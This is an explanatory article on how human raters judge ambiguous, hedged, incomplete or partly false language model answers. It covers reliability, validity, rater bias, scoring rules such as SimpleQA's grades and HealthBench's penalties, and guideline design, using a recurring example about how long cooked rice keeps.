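# Human evaluation of ambiguous language model answers: criteria, impartial raters and cost

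## What human raters do, and why some answers are hard to judge

In human evaluation of language models, people judge the text that a model writes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions, summarise documents and give advice. Their developers need scores to tell whether a new version is better than the last. A computer can score some tasks, for example by checking a multiplication or comparing a multiple-choice answer with a key. But many different summaries or pieces of advice could be equally good, so a person has to read and judge each one. This person is called a rater, or sometimes an annotator or grader.

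Software now does much of this work, but human raters are still needed. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) point out that older measures such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text, track human opinion poorly. They also argue that when users have to agree with a model's decisions, such as which comments are toxic, evaluations should measure those users' judgement. Developers now use language models as graders too, but they check these graders against human ratings, a practice that Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Faults in the human ratings can therefore pass into the automatic ones.

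### From one answer to a system's score

Suppose a user asks a model how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the model answers "a few days, though it depends" without mentioning that the rice should be cooled quickly. The question and answer together form one item, the unit that raters judge. The rater also receives a guideline, the written instructions that define each criterion, or property to look for. Here the criterion is correctness, and the response options are Yes and No. Guerdan and colleagues count the instructions and the options as part of the item, which makes sense because changing either can change the verdict.

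The rater now has two texts to interpret. She must work out what the user wanted to know and what the guideline means by "correct", compare the answer with both, and pick an option. If she may pick only one, the format is a forced choice, and she has to pick even when she finds Yes and No equally reasonable. (Some evaluations let her record both.)

Evaluators often collect several ratings per item and combine them, for example by majority vote. Write N for the number of items and K for the number of ratings per item. If $y_i$ is 1 when most of the K raters chose Yes on item i, and 0 otherwise, the system's score is

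$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

If three raters judge the rice answer and return Yes, Yes and No, the majority verdict is Yes and the item adds one point to the total. The total does not record the dissenting rater's reasons. If one of the other two had also said No, the item would have scored zero, lowering the final score by only half a percentage point in an evaluation of 200 items.

Such items make a score unreliable when they are common. Suppose that 140 of 200 items are clear and the system gets 112 of them right, while raters could reasonably mark the other 60 right or wrong. The score could be anywhere from 112/200, or 56%, to 172/200, or 86%, depending on how raters judge those 60. That proportion of doubtful items is plausible. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items of three benchmarks (standard sets of test items) by how far their human raters agreed.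 Items with only partial consensus made up between 29% and 60% of each benchmark, and items with low consensus between 3% and 50%.

### Where the doubt comes from

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them was tired or misread the page. Kraus and Kroll call this noise and want evaluators to find and remove it. They use "signal" only for disagreement that arises from the task itself, when careful people have reason to differ.

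Some evidence suggests that much disagreement is of this second sort. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders across 14 text-labelling studies. In the seven studies with the more reliable human coding, a model agreed with a held-out human at a rate of about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided the other humans. The models also disagreed far more with one another on those divisive texts. Fatigue among the human coders cannot explain the models' disagreement, so the more likely cause is the text or the codebook, the guideline that the coders worked from. However, the share of plain error could be different when people grade model answers instead of labelling texts.

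*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a task itself can make an answer hard to judge. A task is ambiguous if it provides too little information to identify a single interpretation, and vague if it does not make clear where to draw the line. In the paper's example, raters are asked whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer No, taking the word as a fond name for a supporter of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may answer Yes, knowing it as a slur from the Second World War. The item is ambiguous because this context is missing. If both raters are told that William is a Packers fan in Wisconsin, the item is no longer ambiguous, but they may still disagree about how unkind a joke has to be before it counts as derogatory. This remaining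 disagreement comes from vagueness, which only a better definition in the guideline can reduce.

#### Ambiguous questions

Questions that lack context are common in the question sets developers use to compare models. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 questions from five of these sets and had GPT-4o sort the questions into overlapping types. About 18% lacked essential information ("What is the best team in the league?"), and about 2% had several possible meanings ("What is a transformer?"). Both types are ambiguous as defined above.

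The same researchers then tested how missing context affects raters. Three people compared each pair of answers. Some saw only the question, while others also saw a few facts about the user, such as whether the person asking if coffee is healthy has high blood pressure. With context, the share of ratings that matched the majority rose by roughly 3 to 9 percentage points for all three pairs of models. The gains look real but small, and only one of the six comparisons reached statistical significance.

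The ranking of two models also reversed when both the raters and the models were given context. Without context, raters preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash on 49% of items and GPT-4o on 40%. With it, they preferred GPT-4o on 53% and Gemini on 33%. Gemini stayed ahead when only the raters had the context, so the new answers the models wrote after seeing it probably account for most of the reversal.

The rice question has the same gap, because the user does not name a country. In Britain, the Food Standards Agency's *Home food fact checker*, updated in July 2025, advises people to chill cooked rice as quickly as possible, ideally within one hour, and to eat it within 24 hours. Food Standards Scotland's *Rice* page gives the same limits. American advice allows much longer. The US Department of Health and Human Services allows four to six days for rice, according to the NZ Herald, and Iowa State University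 Extension's *Brown rice* page gives the same range. The US Department of Agriculture's *Leftovers and Food Safety* has no separate limit for rice, but allows three to four days for leftovers in general and says to refrigerate them within two hours. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries allows two days for rice-based leftovers in *Treat your leftovers right*.

"A few days" is therefore sound advice in Chicago but well past the official limit in Leeds. A rater who does not know where the user lives cannot determine whether the answer is correct by looking it up.

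#### Vague criteria

Knowing the country would not remove all the doubt about the rice. The bacterium behind the warnings, *Bacillus cereus*, presumably behaves the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so the official figures probably differ because the authorities accept different levels of risk. If raters must judge whether the answer is "safe" and the guideline doesn't name an authority or a level of risk, each rater has to choose one.

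Raters can disagree widely when a criterion is loosely defined. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests models on detecting money laundering, and three raters judged 28 of the models' written chains of reasoning step by step. On a criterion named Match, a language-technology researcher passed 54% of them, a junior anti-money-laundering practitioner 96% and a senior one 68%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.10, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researcher failed the step whenever the model had cleared an illicit transaction, while the practitioners gave credit for spotting the right features, whatever the verdict. General carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the same raters were unanimous on 27 of the 28 items for another step, Parse. The different readings of Match don't explain the whole gap either, since the two practitioners shared a reading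 and still differed by 28 percentage points.

Poor definitions are an old problem in the field. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text. The reviewers found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all, and wrote instructions without examples or clear rating scales.

#### Hedged, incomplete and mixed answers

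Three further kinds of doubt lie in the answer. An answer hedges when it avoids full commitment, for example by saying "though it depends". A hedge can be right for an ambiguous question, particularly if it names the condition ("in Britain, one day; American agencies allow longer"). The rice answer names no condition, so the user does not learn what the answer depends on. A hedge also does not prove that the question was unclear. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes a model's uncertainty from the ambiguity of the problem, since a model may be uncertain because the problem is too hard for it, or because it invents facts, even when the question has one clear reading.

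An incomplete answer leaves out something the user needed. Every answer omits a lot, so the rater has to decide which omissions count. There is a strong case for counting the answer's failure to mention cooling. Food Standards Scotland warns that the longer cooked rice takes to cool, the more likely bacteria are to produce a toxin, and MPI adds that reheating does not destroy such toxins. A user who leaves the pan on the hob overnight and then counts "a few days" from the morning could fall ill despite following the answer. The omission would still be a fault if the user had named a country, because American advice also sets a time limit for getting food into the fridge.

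Other answers are partly right and partly wrong. For example, the model might have told an American user that rice keeps for four to six days and that thorough reheating destroys any toxin. The first claim matches American advice, but the second is false. A rater who can only choose Yes or No must judge the whole answer by one of these claims, and two careful raters could choose different ones.

The actual rice answer is ambiguous, hedged and incomplete. When three raters mark it No, each may be objecting to a different problem, and readers can't tell which from the combined rating.

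### Reliability, validity and impartiality

Reliability means that a measurement gives the same result when repeated. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people and AI use together, divides it into stability over time, consistency between versions of an evaluation, and consistency among an evaluation's parts. A rater who passes the rice answer on Monday and fails it on Friday, when nothing has changed, is unreliable. Two raters can disagree and both be reliable, for example if a British rater fails the answer every time and an American rater passes it every time.

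Validity means that the measurement captures what the evaluator meant to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error harms reliability, while systematic error, which pushes results in one direction, harms validity. High validity requires high reliability, but as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes, reliability alone is not enough. Validity also depends on the setting. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) holds that researchers must re-examine it whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Raters who follow a guideline that sets 24 hours as the correct limit for rice may judge answers well for a British product but would misjudge the same answers for an American one.

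Stricter rules can reduce disagreement between raters but make their ratings less valid. Kraus and Kroll cite the case of researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers worked hard to get their coders to agree, and succeeded, but the coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. Guerdan and colleagues (2024) make the same point with a hypothetical guideline that marks a comment as derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Every rater would reach the same verdict, but if the list were badly chosen, every evaluation that used it would be misleading.

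Kraus and Kroll conclude that guidelines should not try to define broad everyday concepts exhaustively, and that evaluators should let raters draw on their ordinary understanding. This advice suits some criteria better than others. A strict rule does no harm when raters are checking whether the rice answer mentions cooling, because they can see this directly. But helpfulness depends on what people want from advice, so if a rule reduced it to a word count, raters would agree more often without measuring helpfulness.

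A rater is impartial when nothing outside the criteria systematically influences the rating. If the criterion is correctness, outside influences include the name of the company behind the model and the rater's own expectations. The main finding of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) is that users' ratings of language models reflect what the users expected more than how the models performed.

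Raters can agree completely and still be partial. Suppose a user says she lives in Chicago, and the guideline defines a correct answer as one that fits official advice where the user lives. Three British raters, who all grew up with the one-day rule, mark "a few days" as wrong without checking. They agree perfectly, but by the guideline all three are mistaken. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes a similar problem in tests where simulated customers stand in for real ones. Caban calls a panel's unanimous scores "a high-reliability measurement of the wrong thing" if the simulation misrepresents some speakers.

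Adding raters of the same kind does not help, as a little algebra makes plain. On a numerical scale, let q be the score an answer deserves under the criteria, b a bias that all the raters share, and $e_k$ the random error of rater k. Each rating is then $x_k = q + b + e_k$, and the average of K ratings is

$$\bar{x} = q + b + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

If the random errors are independent and centred on zero, the last term shrinks towards zero as K grows, but the bias b stays the same size. Because b shifts every rater's score equally, it does not affect the differences between raters, and no measure of their agreement can detect it. To find it, an evaluator has to change the suspected influence while keeping the answer and the criteria fixed, for instance by giving the same Chicago item to raters who grew up with American advice.

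## Rules for scoring hedged, incomplete and ambiguous answers

Evaluators can settle many doubtful cases before rating starts by writing rules for them into the guideline. To score "a few days, though it depends", raters need to know which country's advice applies, whether "it depends" weakens the answer, and how much the missing advice on cooling matters.

### One answer under three rules

A strict rule gives credit only to an answer that meets every requirement. Suppose the guideline requires a storage time that fits official advice, a statement of what that time depends on, and advice to cool the rice quickly. The rice answer doesn't say what the time depends on or mention cooling, so it scores 0 wherever the user lives.

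A lenient rule gives full credit if the main claim is right on at least one reasonable reading of the question. "A few days" fits American advice, so the answer scores 1.

A partial-credit rule gives points for each requirement an answer meets. Suppose a storage time that fits some country's advice earns 5 points, cooling earns 3 and the condition earns 2. An answer that meets only the first requirement scores 5 out of 10, or 0.5.

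The choice of rule can move a whole system's score a long way. In the earlier example, a system got 112 of 140 clear items right, and another 60 items were doubtful. If all 60 resembled the rice answer, the results would be:

| Rule | Score for the rice answer | Score for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 112/200 = 56% |
| Partial credit | 0.5 | 142/200 = 71% |
| Lenient | 1 | 172/200 = 86% |

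Developers use both strict and partial-credit rules. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports results from several medical benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional, which gives partial credit, and PhysicianBench, which passes a model on a case only if it clears every checkpoint.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, applied two rules to the same criteria. They wrote 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria, and used an automatic grader to judge answers from 11 models. On average, the models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria. The researchers also calculated a score that gives nothing to an answer meeting fewer than ten criteria. If an answer meets s of the 30, its credit is

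$$c = \frac{\max(0,\; s-9)}{21}$$

An answer that meets 20 criteria earns 67% under simple averaging but 52% under this formula, and one that meets nine drops from 30% to zero. The models' scores fell to between 17.8% and 32.9%.

The threshold of ten came from physicians' answers to 285 of the cases. Other physicians judged that these answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average. The median was nine, so at least half of the answers would get no points under the formula, and three quarters met 14 criteria or fewer. A rule that required all 30 would therefore fail almost all of these answers. Before adopting a strict rule, evaluators should check that good human answers can pass it.

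### Which reading of the question counts

Some evaluators exclude ambiguous questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, each of which had to have a single, indisputable answer. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company". A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions where the two answers matched. Even then, a check of 1,000 questions suggested that about 3% were faulty. Some were still ambiguous, such as those that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying.

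Such screening makes answers easier to score, but the resulting test can't show how a model handles a question like the one about rice. AmbigQA, a question set that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2020, kept the ambiguous questions instead. Its annotators rewrote each question once for every reading they found and recorded an answer to each version. For the rice question, the list might give one day for "in Britain" and three to six days for "in the United States". Raters could then see which readings an answer covers, but they would still need a rule on whether covering one is enough.

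Google requires its search raters to represent people who live in a given place and speak its language, and each task pairs a search query with a locale. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes the current manual, a 182-page edition from September 2025 for about 16,000 contract raters. The manual also sorts queries by what the searcher wants, such as a fact, a particular website or a place to visit, and has a separate type for queries with several possible aims. Under this system, a rater assigned to Britain would mark "a few days" down, while a rater assigned to the United States would not. Both would be following the manual, and Google could report the two results separately.

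Evidence from medicine suggests that settling the reading is worth the effort. HealthBench is a set of health conversations from OpenAI, and physicians wrote the criteria for scoring the models' replies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of them. For a subset of cases, other physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained:

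| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge itself unsettled | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Raters disagreed about twice as often when the question was unclear, but whether the medicine was settled made almost no difference. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Supplying the missing context should help, but most of the disagreement would remain.

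### Hedges, abstentions and clarifying questions

SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct answer contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect answer contradicts the reference. Any other answer counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues wrote these rules for an automatic grader, but human raters face the same decisions.

Under the rules, tentative wording doesn't change the grade. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct, and a wrong name counts as incorrect even if the answer is hedged.

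Answers that list several possibilities are harder to grade. Suppose a model replies that the children are either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. Wei and colleagues graded this as incorrect. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, grade it as not attempted because it never commits to one pair. They accept a list of candidates only if the model settles on the right one. This rule seems fairer to a model that admits it is unsure, and it still gives no credit for listing every possibility.

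Approximate answers also need a rule. Wei and colleagues treated "around 100k" as not attempted when the reference was 120k, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure. They required other numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, and under that rule the grader rejected 8,333 when the reference was 8,282. Haas and colleagues gave each numerical reference an acceptable range. They generally required small counts to be exact, and allowed about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones. A range would help with the rice question only if the guideline also specified how many days "a few" covers.

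#### What an abstention is worth

The guideline also has to decide how an abstention affects the final score. Wei and colleagues combined two percentages into an F-score: the share of all questions that a model gets right, and the share it gets right among those it attempts. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n questions not attempted, this is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

They warn that this formula rewards a model for guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The threshold can be lower, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the F-score the model would get by abstaining. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

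As an alternative, they suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for an incorrect one. If q is the chance that a guess is right, guessing pays only when

$$q - p(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

With p = 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

Results from Haas and colleagues show how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same F-score, 28.3% and 28.2%. Claude attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 16.3% of the whole set wrong, while Gemini attempted 96.9% and got 69.1% wrong. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, Claude would score 2.9 points per hundred questions and Gemini −41.3. The F-score suits settings where a wrong answer does little harm, but a penalty for errors makes more sense when they could be dangerous, as in advice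 on food safety.

Some abstentions still help the user. Climate Policy Radar, which builds search tools for climate-policy documents, has its raters record whether a system tried to respond. Its guidebook adds an option between answering and declining, "no, but provides context", to distinguish replies that decline the question but offer something relevant from bare refusals.

#### Clarifying questions

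If a model replied to the rice question by asking, "Which country are you in?", SimpleQA would count this as not attempted. That is reasonable in a test where every question has a single answer, because asking for more context only avoids the task.

Other rule sets treat clarifying questions differently. In TREC BioGen, a 2024 evaluation of model answers to clinical questions, raters split each answer into single claims. Under its *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs*, a question to the user is not a claim, so it neither earns nor loses credit. HealthBench has criteria about seeking context, so a model can gain points by asking. However, physicians found these criteria difficult to apply. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the physicians disagreed on 30.0% of such judgements, the highest rate among seven groups of criteria. The rate was lowest for criteria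 about hedging, at 19.2%.

A sensible rule would give credit for a clarifying question only if the answer depends on the missing fact, as it does in the rice question. But if the evaluation ends after one reply, a clarifying question leaves the user without a storage time. A reply that gives both the British and American limits, labeled by country, is more helpful, and the guideline could reserve full credit for it.

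### Omissions and false statements

A guideline has to separate serious omissions from harmless ones. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) does this in the manual for its Goal Displacement Benchmark, which tests whether models offer comfort in place of practical help. Raters score each answer from 0 to 3 on how far it advances the user's goal. An answer that a person could act on without further information scores 3, even if it is not exhaustive. It falls to 2 only if it lacks something critical. By that standard, the rice answer should score no higher than 2, because it doesn't mention cooling.

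Raters still have to judge which points are critical, and raters in the CQA-Eval study of clinical answers agreed poorly about omissions. Listing the critical points for each question in advance leaves less for each rater to decide.

The TREC BioGen guidelines assess completeness by having raters label each claim in an answer as required, unnecessary, borderline or inappropriate. A borderline claim is relevant but not needed, such as an experimental treatment when the question concerns established ones. An inappropriate claim could harm the patient. These labels work well for identifying padding, but on their own they can't identify omissions, because raters label only the claims an answer contains.

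Evaluators who reuse SimpleQA's grades have not agreed on how to treat incomplete answers. In the original rules, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but "one of them is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other one" is not attempted. The two replies contain the same information, and only the second admits the gap. Later versions vary:

- In *Cortex* (2026), an incomplete answer is incorrect, and one too vague to make a factual claim is not attempted.
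- In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), an answer is incorrect if it lacks critical information.
- In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), an answer is correct if it matches, implies or covers the reference.
- *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) adds a fourth grade, "partial answer", for replies that are accurate but have the wrong level of detail.

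Readers should therefore check the exact rules before comparing two scores, even when both evaluations use the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted".

#### When part of an answer is false

Under SimpleQA's original rules, one false statement can make an otherwise correct answer incorrect, as when "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is given as the names of Barack Obama's children. Haas and colleagues narrowed this rule so that raters ignore extra information that doesn't contradict the reference. This works well for trivia, where a stray remark about someone's career is harmless, but it can be dangerous for advice. The earlier answer that gave an American user the right storage time but made a false claim about reheating would pass if the reference contained only the storage time.

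HealthBench handles such cases with penalties. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and negative points go to behaviour that a good answer should avoid. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the method, the score for conversation i is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of points for criterion j, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer fits the criterion's description and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1.

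Suppose evaluators using the rice rubric above also deduct 8 points for a dangerous falsehood. The answer about reheating earns 5 points for its storage time and loses 8, so it scores −3/10, or −0.3. The original rice answer contains no such falsehood and keeps its score of 0.5.

Evaluators must then decide whether an answer's score can be negative. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* allows this, but the procedure in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises negative scores to zero. If a system scores −0.3 on one answer and 0.9 on another, its average is 0.3 when the negative score is kept and 0.45 when it is raised to zero. Raising negative scores to zero limits how much one dangerous answer can lower a system's average, which seems unwise when the evaluation is meant to detect such answers.

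Penalties make up a large part of HealthBench. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 30% of the criteria (12,218 of 41,180) described content to avoid.

A guideline can also rank false statements against omissions without assigning points to either. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) uses a five-level scale from 0 to 1 and includes an instruction that stating a false fact is worse than leaving the same fact out.

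Ariel and Laban exclude factual errors from the main score. Their raters judge whether an answer addresses the user's goal and record any false information in a separate note. A confident, detailed and wrong answer can therefore score 2 or even 3. This keeps the criterion clear, but readers who see only the score could mistake such an answer for good advice.

### When two criteria conflict

An answer can do well on one criterion and badly on another. If raters must give a single score, each has to decide which criterion matters more. Many guidelines therefore use a separate score for each criterion. According to Rijo, Google's raters judge the quality of a web page on one scale and how well it meets the searcher's needs on another. An excellent page can still fail on the second scale if it answers the wrong question. Raters give the lowest quality grade to any page with a harmful or deceptive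 purpose, whatever its other merits.

Ariel and Laban's raters assign each answer up to three scores, which the researchers never average. The scores cover progress towards the goal, whether the answer takes account of any hard constraint, such as a lack of savings, and how far emotional support has replaced practical content. In one of the manual's examples, a 60-year-old has $40,000 saved for retirement, and the model's reply gives several sentences of reassurance before specific, usable advice. A single rating would not show both that the reply scores 3 out of 3 for the goal and that it scores 2 out of 3 for replacing practical content with emotional support, where higher is worse.

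Caution and usefulness often conflict when a model tells the user to see a doctor. The right score depends on who will read the advice and how urgent the problem is, so the guideline has to specify both. The TREC BioGen guidelines class such a recommendation as unnecessary, which fits their setting because clinicians review the answers before any patient receives them. In Ariel and Laban's manual, a vague referral scores 1 if the answer contains nothing else of use, but a direction to call emergency services scores 3 when the user is in immediate danger.

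Raters also need to know what to do when they cannot choose between two scores. Ariel and Laban tell them to take the lower score if the two are adjacent, and to flag the answer for discussion if they are further apart. The first instruction should make raters more consistent, but it counts doubt against the model on progress towards the goal and in the model's favour on displacement, where a lower score is better. Evaluators who want doubt always to count against the model, as they might for safety advice, can write "choose the worse score" instead.

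### Point-by-point rubrics and overall standards

All the systems described so far divide the judgement into parts. Evaluators can instead ask whether the work as a whole meets a standard people already use. Epoch AI, a research group, did this in November 2026 when it graded models' work against what it expects of its own employees.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, uses an overall standard for code changes written by a model, which is whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would merge the change. Version 2.0 keeps this standard. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers built the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each.

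An overall standard can catch faults that a checklist misses. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined code changes that had passed an older benchmark's automatic tests, which worked as a list of specific requirements. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes.

However, people apply overall standards inconsistently, and METR had to adjust its estimate for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Standards also vary from person to person, so a report that would satisfy one employer could disappoint another. If raters had to decide whether a food safety adviser would send the rice answer to a member of the public, most would probably say no, even if nobody had thought to list cooling as a requirement. But a plain No does not show which fault caused it.

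Rubrics show why an answer received its score, because anyone can look up which points it missed. But the score also depends on who chose those points. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench's human authors for weighting the criteria without a transparent rationale. Some points may also be wrong. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional against medical guidelines, using a language model and some manual verification. The guidelines supported 881 criteria and contradicted only 28, but agreement between raters would not reveal these mistakes.

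Raters can still disagree when a judgement is divided into parts. In HealthBench, physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts on individual criteria and disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases.

FrontierCode combines hidden tests with a rubric that the maintainers wrote, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) explains that the maintainers separated "blockers", which would stop them from merging a change, from lesser faults such as poor style. This prevents several small merits from outweighing a fatal flaw, as they can in a simple point total. A rice rubric could work the same way. A storage time that is unsafe where the user lives would be a blocker, while clumsy wording would lose a point or two. The 40 hours per task show how much expert time such a rubric can take.

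### How evaluators write a guideline

Evaluators usually draft the scoring rules, try them on a few items, discuss disagreements, add examples and settle the wording before the main rating begins. Ariel and Laban published an unusually full account of this process. Their benchmark has 230 scenarios and 4,134 answers from 18 models, and the two of them scored every answer.

The draft should describe what each score looks like in practice, not just label it "poor" or "good". Ariel and Laban describe a goal score of 1 as an answer that names the user's goal but offers nothing to act on, and they quote typical phrases such as "there are many factors to consider". They also tell raters to score the goal first and not to change that score after judging the other criteria.

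In the pilot, the two authors scored the same ten answers independently and then discussed any scores that differed by two points or more. They disagreed about a training plan for a diabetic user that ignored the diabetes. The author with clinical training gave it 0 for the goal because following the plan could cause harm, while the other gave it 2 because it contained practical steps. Both scores were defensible under the draft rules. The authors added a rule that an answer which ignores a binding constraint can score at most 1, and their scores changed to 0 and 1.

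The authors also disagreed about displacement. They had told raters to imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence and to judge what was left. For one piece of career advice, one author scored the displacement as 3 and the other as 1, partly because they disagreed about whether a sentence praising the user's courage was support or context. They then added percentages to the test, so that an answer with 30% to 60% of its sentences left scores 2, and both gave the advice a 2. The percentages probably helped with borderline totals, but raters could still disagree about which sentences are supportive.

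Evaluators can also use an automatic grader to find doubtful cases. Haas and colleagues had one score each answer ten times, then read the answers whose grades varied most. These included hedges, soft refusals and approximate numbers, and they then wrote new rules for these cases. This method saves human time, but it will miss cases that the grader gets wrong every time.

The most useful cases then become worked examples. Ariel and Laban's nine include a reply to an uninsured user with diabetes who cannot afford insulin. The model says that "there are programs out there" but names none. The example explains why this reply deserves only 1 for the goal, though raters might be tempted to give it 2. An entry for the rice question might read: "If the user gives no country, accept any official limit as long as the answer names the country. If it doesn't, give at most half marks."

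The rules should stay fixed once the main rating starts. If evaluators change a rule partway through, they need to rate the earlier items again, because they scored those by a different standard. Ariel and Laban report that they made their rule changes before the main rating and revised no scores afterwards.

Their published manual is less consistent than this account suggests. It omits both the limit for answers that ignore a constraint and the percentages for the deletion test. It also allows an answer to score 2 or 3 for the goal without acknowledging the constraint, which conflicts with the new limit. Another team following the printed text could therefore score some answers differently from the authors. Evaluators should publish the exact version their raters used.

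Ariel and Laban also tested whether outsiders could apply their rules. They recruited two lay raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to score 191 answers. The raters received descriptions of each score, four worked examples and a comprehension check. Ariel and Laban measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Agreement between the two raters was 0.89 for the goal, 0.89 for constraints and 0.79 for displacement. Agreement between the raters' average and Ariel and Laban's own scores was 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82.

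These figures are high for people who had no part in writing the rules, so a short guideline with good examples may work for new raters. But only two lay raters took part. The authors also wrote every scenario themselves and redesigned any that lacked clear boundaries for raters, so agreement would probably be lower on questions from real users, who often leave out facts that a rater needs.

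## Judging whole answers, single sentences or pairs

Once the scoring rules are settled, evaluators have to decide whether raters will score whole answers, score them sentence by sentence, or choose between two answers. This decision can change whether an answer passes.

Suppose a user in Chicago asks how long cooked rice keeps, and a model replies:

1. Cooked rice keeps for four to six days in the fridge.
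2. Store it in a sealed container.
3. Reheat it until it is steaming hot.
4. Thorough reheating destroys any toxin.

Assume that the first three sentences fit American advice. The fourth is false, and the answer never mentions cooling the rice quickly.

A rater who judges the whole answer sees the question and all four sentences, and gives one score per criterion. The system's score is the average over all items. Raters may disagree about correctness, as they can with any partly false answer.

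A rater who works by sentence usually sees the same text but judges only one highlighted sentence. Evaluators then need a rule for combining the verdicts. Averaging gives this answer 3/4, but it rewards padding, since adding six true but trivial sentences would raise the score to 9/10. A stricter rule fails any answer that contains a false sentence, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. If each sentence has an independent 2% chance of being false, a six-sentence answer passes 89% of the time and a twelve-sentence answer 78%. Like the claim labels in TREC BioGen, neither rule penalises the answer for omitting advice on cooling.

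A rater who compares answers sees the question with two replies and picks the better one or, in some studies, can call a tie. A system's score is usually its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. If one reply makes a false claim and the other is an unhelpful hedge, such as "a few days, though it depends", a flawed answer wins whichever one the rater picks.

### Splitting long texts into clauses

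*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on computer-written summaries of at least 150 words. In 73% of the papers, people did not judge these long summaries. Of the 44 papers in which they did, 37 had raters judge each summary as a whole and only six used smaller units.

The researchers then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. The criterion was faithfulness, meaning that the source text supports what the summary states. For each summary, they collected three ratings of the whole text and three yes-or-no verdicts on every clause. A summary's clause-level score was the share of its clauses that a rater judged faithful:

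$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m} F_c$$

Here $m$ is the number of clauses, and $F_c$ is 1 for a faithful clause and 0 otherwise. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. The systems ranked in the same order under both formats.

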